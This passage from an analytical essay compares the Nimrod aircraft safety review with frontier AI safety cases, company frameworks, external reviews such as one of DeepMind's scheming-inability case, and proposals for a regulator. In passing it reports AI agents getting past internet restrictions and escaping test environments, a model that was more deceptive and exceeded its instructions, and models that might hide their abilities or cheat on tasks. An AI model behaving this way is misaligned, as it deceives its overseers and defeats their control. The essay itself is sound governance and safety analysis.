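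The largest difference is that people who want to misuse a model deliberately search for gaps in its safeguards, whereas leaking fuel reaches gaps in insulation by accident. Buhl and colleagues also warn that a future model might itself change its behaviour to pass a test. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of harmful attempts, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once, and can then tell others how to do it. An average failure rate is a reasonable measure for a pipe coupling, but it would badly understate the risk from a determined attacker.

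### What developers now require of themselves

Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in earlier editions of their safety frameworks, the company-wide policies for managing risks from their models. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* relies on capability thresholds. The company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it intends to release the model. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

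In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. The framework's risk process covers released models and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around human oversight. Feakins and colleagues' criticism partly applies here, because much of the process concerns models that people are already using.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation to continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make these safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The comparison with aviation is loose, because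 civil aircraft certification does not require safety cases. The paper does not document a link to the Nimrod review.

Many of the guidelines concern practical controls. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that developers should avoid rewarding models that cheat at their tasks, and should track whether models recognise that they are being tested. They should use versions of the model from the same training run to attack the sandbox, the isolated computer environment that contains the model, and close any gaps they find. They should also keep unalterable records of what the models did. If OpenAI follows its own advice, it will check claims about containment against the real system, a kind of check that was missing from the Nimrod Safety Case. However, a model that is hiding its abilities might not attack as well as it could, so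 a failed attack is only limited evidence that the sandbox is secure.

The approval process is stricter than the one the MOD used. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, explains that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and that any of them should be able to veto the training run. The run should pause automatically if nobody responds to an urgent safety alert in time. The managers in charge of a run should be accountable for its safety case and incident response, and their performance reviews should reflect this.

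That makes them rather like duty holders, and it should give them a reason to read what they sign. But it could also discourage them from recording problems that reflect badly on them, unless the company rewards candour. All of the managers also work for a company that wants the run to succeed, so they may be unwilling to use their veto.

The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, so they did not address what happens once staff or customers start using a model. By 18 November OpenAI had gone further, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it cannot yet be confident of how a model will behave. It relies more on the model's own behaviour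 as it gives the model wider access. This is much closer to the through-life approach, although reviewers will have to consider whether a model that was safe in a sandbox is still safe outside it. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that outside assessors are to complement the safety cases.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed applying a similar principle to the whole industry. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI wants common standards because a developer that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. This commercial pressure also makes paper safety more likely.

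The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether the September plan would be enough, but thought it would put the company far ahead of current practice if it "fully implemented the real versions of all of this". David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, was less hopeful. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* summarises his essay of 3 October, which blamed OpenAI's culture and its rush from one launch to the next for leaving too little room for care. He thought AI companies needed redundant safeguards like those in nuclear plants and busy airports, and that new rules alone would not be enough. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its practices. Robinson is only one former employee, but he wrote the reports himself.

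In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers found in internal tests that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and exceeded its instructions. Both decisions came before the company reported that it had introduced safety cases, so they are evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes act on a danger once somebody has found it, but not that writing a safety case helps them find one.

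## Independent review and regulation of AI developers

AI companies still make most of the decisions about whether their own models are safe. The Nimrod review is obviously useful to anyone who wants an outsider to decide, because Haddon-Cave wanted a regulator separate from the people who flew and paid for the aircraft, and Britain created one. Yet no prominent proposal for an AI regulator, audit scheme or licence appears to be based on his report. The report could still contribute to the debate, but it supports less of the case for a regulator than one might expect.

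### The argument from Nimrod

An argument for regulating AI developers along these lines would run:

1. Developers gain from releasing their models.
2. People who gain from operating a system tend to judge its risks badly.
3. Somebody else should therefore judge the risks, and that person must be independent, competent and able to stop a release.

An aircraft accident cannot support the first premise, which is about AI companies, but it hardly needs support.

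Nimrod is one example of the second premise. Haddon-Cave found that financial targets had displaced airworthiness at the MOD. But the officials were trying to save money and did not profit from each flight, so their incentives were weaker than those of a company with a product to sell. They also erred partly because they believed an old aircraft must be safe, which an outsider could easily have believed too. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that developers sometimes act against their commercial interest. The second premise must therefore be about what usually happens, and the best evidence for it will come from AI companies. After several AI agents escaped their test environments in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". She wanted mandatory incident reporting and a power to investigate.

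The conclusion sets three conditions for reviewers: independence, competence and the power to stop operations. QinetiQ was a separate company, yet it approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports, so independence is not enough. Its engineers could have understood those reports, so competence is not enough either unless somebody makes the reviewer do the work. The accident is poor evidence about the power to stop operations, because nobody who understood the hazard tried and failed to ground the fleet.

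A legal veto cannot make up for weak technical staff, because a regulator can only act on the dangers it finds. In a hypothetical case, an adviser finds the danger in a model 60% of the time, and the company follows the advice half the time, so the adviser prevents 30% of dangerous releases. A regulator that stops every release in which it finds a danger, but finds the danger only 20% of the time, prevents 20%.

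The regulator that Britain set up after the Nimrod review is still part of the MOD, so its closest equivalent at an AI company would be a safety board that bypasses product managers and reports to the directors. People who want a state regulator need precedents from civil industries. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *New rules?* (2024) uses three civil regulatory regimes to argue that AI needs independent institutions with adequate resources and statutory backing.

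### Citations of the review and shared reasoning

Writers on AI and software who cite Haddon-Cave, such as Feakins and colleagues, mostly do so to explain how safety cases fail. Of their works, *Safety cases for frontier AI* comes closest to the argument for a regulator, by calling for capable reviewers.

*Ethical Assurance* (2021), a paper on the responsible design of data-driven technologies, mentions Nimrod as a well-known failure that sceptics can use against safety cases. It responds that part of the trouble was "organisational malaise" at BAE Systems, which produced the Nimrod safety case. This is partly fair, but blaming only the contractor would overlook its customer, the MOD, whose own team misjudged the fatal hazard.

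*DesCert* (2022), on designing systems so that they are easier to certify, argues that accidents like Nimrod can arise from a combination of bad design, poor maintenance, inept management and weak regulation. No evaluator would have the resources to find every flaw in a safety case that covered all of these in full. In the paper's view, the Nimrod Safety Case distracted people from a simple requirement, that fuel and ignition should not meet outside the engine's combustion chamber. On this view, better reviewers cannot fix a safety argument that nobody can follow, so developers should make systems whose safety is easy to argue for. Frontier AI developers would find this standard hard to meet.

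Other proposals share Haddon-Cave's reasoning without citing him. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, would give an independent regulator the power to license developers and would ban AI systems that have no safety case. It does not mention Nimrod, and supports its proposals with warnings from AI scientists and promises that governments and companies made at the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits.

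### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, reports on an independent review of a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. In the safety case, DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need to be very good at hiding its actions and would need to understand its own situation, and its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short.

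Six people spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. The paper's contributors came from Arcadia Impact's AI governance taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI. Between them, the reviewers knew about safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, had helped invent, so the paper's favourable verdict on the method is not fully independent.

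The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, an approach they took from Leveson to counter confirmation bias. After a first reading, they checked the logic, drew up their own model of the system and identified several ways it could cause severe harm. They then looked for counterexamples, assessed the test results and wrote three counter-cases. Much of what they needed was missing or vague.

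| What the reviewers wanted to know | What the published safety case told them |
|---|---|
| What decision does it support? | It was unclear whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had written it as research |
| What counts as severe harm? | No definition; the reviewers chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties |
| What exactly is the system? | It did not settle whether the claim covered the model alone or also its tools, memory and monitoring |
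| Who will use it? | "Internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| What could go wrong? | Three scenarios in prose, with no structured log of hazards and no targets for reducing risk |
| How long is it valid? | For immediate successors within four months, with no measurable conditions for ending it sooner |

The question about the system is the most relevant to Nimrod, where the danger came from a combination of parts. The reviewers' model of the system had 11 components, including the people who approve the work, the software that gives the language model its instructions and the gateway to its tools. DeepMind had tested only the language model. Barrett and colleagues thought that dangerous abilities could also emerge once a language model has memory and tools.

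They also disputed the premise that an AI would need great skill at concealment to do severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a software error. In both cases someone or something had privileged access to a system and the ordinary controls failed, without any concealment. The first example is good, but the second falls short of the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Because both were accidents, they show that severe harm is possible without concealment but provide little evidence of how often overseers would miss deliberate sabotage.

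The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly at DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the more important claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the tests drew out the model's best performance. It was also likely to strengthen some of these abilities itself, since planning and understanding other people's beliefs make a product more useful.

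The paper's third counter-case, which is the closest to Haddon-Cave's reasoning, is that tests of a product are insufficient without evidence about the organisation behind it. The developer must control changes to the model, protect the tests from interference, employ competent people and have managers who can resist commercial pressure. The paper does not list the Nimrod review among its references, so this is shared reasoning rather than a documented link.

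DeepMind clarified its main claim before the reviewers began and could comment on a draft near the end, but they had little other contact. The reviewers had no access to the engineering documents that would normally accompany a safety case, and could not tell whether these existed. Their review is therefore not a finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They recommend that in future trusted reviewers be able to run tests independently, inspect logs and observe the monitoring in operation. They also judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, which would be harsh if DeepMind had meant it as research. Barrett and colleagues praised the company for publishing the document and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

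Even so, they did what QinetiQ had not done in its official role, though they had no official role themselves. Many of their doubts arose during the first unstructured reading, particularly among the more experienced members. A regulator with the power to return incomplete safety cases could have sent this one back within weeks and asked for the missing material.

One of their recommendations is to name the company, not its employees, as a safety case's author, because people find criticism uncomfortable and need a culture without blame. This is in tension with the British reforms after Nimrod, in which the MOD made named duty holders answerable for risk. The two ideas are compatible if engineers can report doubts without fear and a named executive still has to accept the remaining risk.

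### Reviewers whom companies invite

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, has had closer contact with developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. This is useful because readers would otherwise have to guess what a company had withheld. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the aim is to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals rather than one model at a time, which would partly answer the third counter-case.

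This is also roughly what companies promised in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to this and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match it. An embedded evaluator could see a model during training, while it is still easy to change, much as the American regulator of nuclear submarines sits in on trials. But that regulator works for the state, whereas a company that invites evaluators in can usually ask them to leave.

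Later in September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that it was not legally enforceable.

### Applying the four tests

The four tests of independence are who appoints the reviewer, who pays the reviewer, whether the reviewer can stop the activity, and whether the reviewer answers to someone who needs the activity to continue.

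The main weakness of private auditing is how auditors are appointed. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposals in which governments license private organisations that compete to certify developers. If developers can choose among them, a strict certifier may lose business to a lenient one. Audit laws such as Illinois's require outside scrutiny, but they do not remove this conflict of interest if developers still select the auditor. A regulator could instead assign auditors, or forbid developers to dismiss one without publicly giving their reasons.

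Payment is less clear-cut. METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens, meaning the use of their models, for its work. An evaluator cannot test a private model without access, so accepting it is hardly a sign of corruption, but the company can make the evaluator's work impossible by withdrawing it. A levy on all developers, collected and distributed by a public body, would reduce that power.

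LawAI would rather require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to assess it carefully. This should work reasonably well for harms that insurers can afford to cover. It works less well for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer, because the insurer can lose no more than its own capital, however large the damage.

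The European Commission's oversight is the only arrangement now in force that clearly passes the third test. Under the European Union's AI Act, the Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models, and its enforcement powers over them took effect in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model with the help of independent experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers concern the European market, so they are a weaker check on what a company does with a model inside an American laboratory.

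The Commission also has to find out about serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty to report them exists to reduce the gap between what developers and governments know. It warns that officials could defeat this purpose by relying only on a definition written for AI systems in particular uses. Lawyers may therefore dispute what a developer has to report, which leaves room for a company to disclose little.

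On the fourth test, the Commission does not answer to any developer, but it also wants Europe to have a successful AI industry. Embedded evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill, and so would an auditor under the White House accord unless the government gives it some protection. Outsiders must therefore rely on the evaluators' integrity, which the rules do little to protect. This does not prove that the evaluators will be lenient, and METR and the DeepMind reviewers have both published criticism.

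### British proposals for a regulator

Britain has debated an AI regulator for years without creating one. In a January 2026 parliamentary debate published by Westminster Brief, a speaker complained that the government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and then stalled. In June, Baroness Alexander told the House of Lords that cross-sector regulation "will come" and that the only question was when (Hansard, 2026). The government's September update on AI listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had held hearings on AI, called for a comprehensive bill and a single regulator. Haddon-Cave had also wanted a single authority, but for the airworthiness of military aircraft, a far narrower subject.

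Much of the disagreement is about the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, which tests models with the companies' cooperation. ControlAI would turn it into a regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The group's general plan would require a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 calculations and would let a safety board order shutdowns. The proposal would easily pass the third test but is weaker on the fourth, because the department also promotes the technology industry, much as the MOD had to keep aircraft both safe and flying.

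The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) takes the opposite view. It recommends making the AI Safety Institute independent by law but keeping it out of regulation, because companies trust a technical body more than an enforcer. It suggests that a separate regulator for frontier AI may eventually be necessary. It also warns that the government made its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation less effective by never giving it the independence it had intended. The Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* also recommends that the AI Safety Institute remain scientific, and leaves open whether to add a new regulator or extend the powers of existing ones. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, propose a flexible regulator that would oversee the most advanced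 AI development using principles rather than detailed rules.

Trust matters, and Barrett and colleagues worried that their criticism might discourage companies from publishing safety cases at all. But a system that depends on trust gives companies the most influence when they have something to hide. It seems better to separate the two jobs, with a scientific body that develops the tests and a regulator that can compel disclosure and act on the results. Britain would have to fund both. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute put the government's commitment to the safety institute at £400 million to the end of the decade, compared with £10 million to start building AI skills at existing regulators.

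### The case against a regulator

Expertise is scarce, and most of it is inside the companies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* accepts this and suggests first requiring developers to send their safety cases to a regulator that could not yet block a release. Officials would learn from reading them, and Parliament or Congress could add powers if evidence of danger grew. The documents could pile up unread, as BAE Systems' reports did, so the regulator should at least have to publish a response to each one.

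The DeepMind review suggests that the number of staff is not the main obstacle. Reviewing ten models a year at four person-months each would take 40 person-months, or between three and four full-time reviewers. A real regulator would need several times as many, since this review covered one kind of risk, had no access to the system and completed only one round of comments, but it would still be a small agency. Recruiting people with the right skills, and keeping them when AI companies pay much more, would be harder than funding the posts.

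Time is a greater problem. The review took three months, whereas OpenAI had planned to release its next model about a month after the previous one. A regulator working at that pace would delay useful products and might finish its report after the company had replaced the model. Companies outside its jurisdiction could move ahead in the meantime. The MOD faced no such competition when it decided whether to fly the Nimrod, so the Nimrod review gives little guidance on this. Regulators could save time by following a model from the start of training and by examining the company's general arrangements once for several models. They could also reserve full approval for models with much greater abilities.

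Regulatory capture is a risk under any system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes that judging an argument is subjective, which gives officials more room to favour a company than a fixed rule would. But lobbyists may find it easier to influence the writing of a rule than the review of each safety case, and the paper does not claim that either approach is clearly harder for companies to game. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help reduce the risk under both approaches.

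A regulator may also receive no safety case worth reviewing. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term to mean an argument that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime is below perhaps 0.25%. If companies cannot make such an argument, a regulator has to refuse approval or accept something weaker. Political pressure will favour acceptance, and a regulator that gives way will have endorsed a safety case that does not deserve it.

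Audits can also check that procedures were followed but miss whether the system is safe, as Haddon-Cave complained. Even the DeepMind review partly did this, listing many departures from the notation's rules that a developer could correct without making its model any safer. The reviewers did more valuable work when they asked what the model could access, who would notice if it went wrong and whether the tests resembled real use. A law that requires an audit should therefore require the auditor to test some of the safety case's claims on the working system, and to choose those claims without the developer's help.
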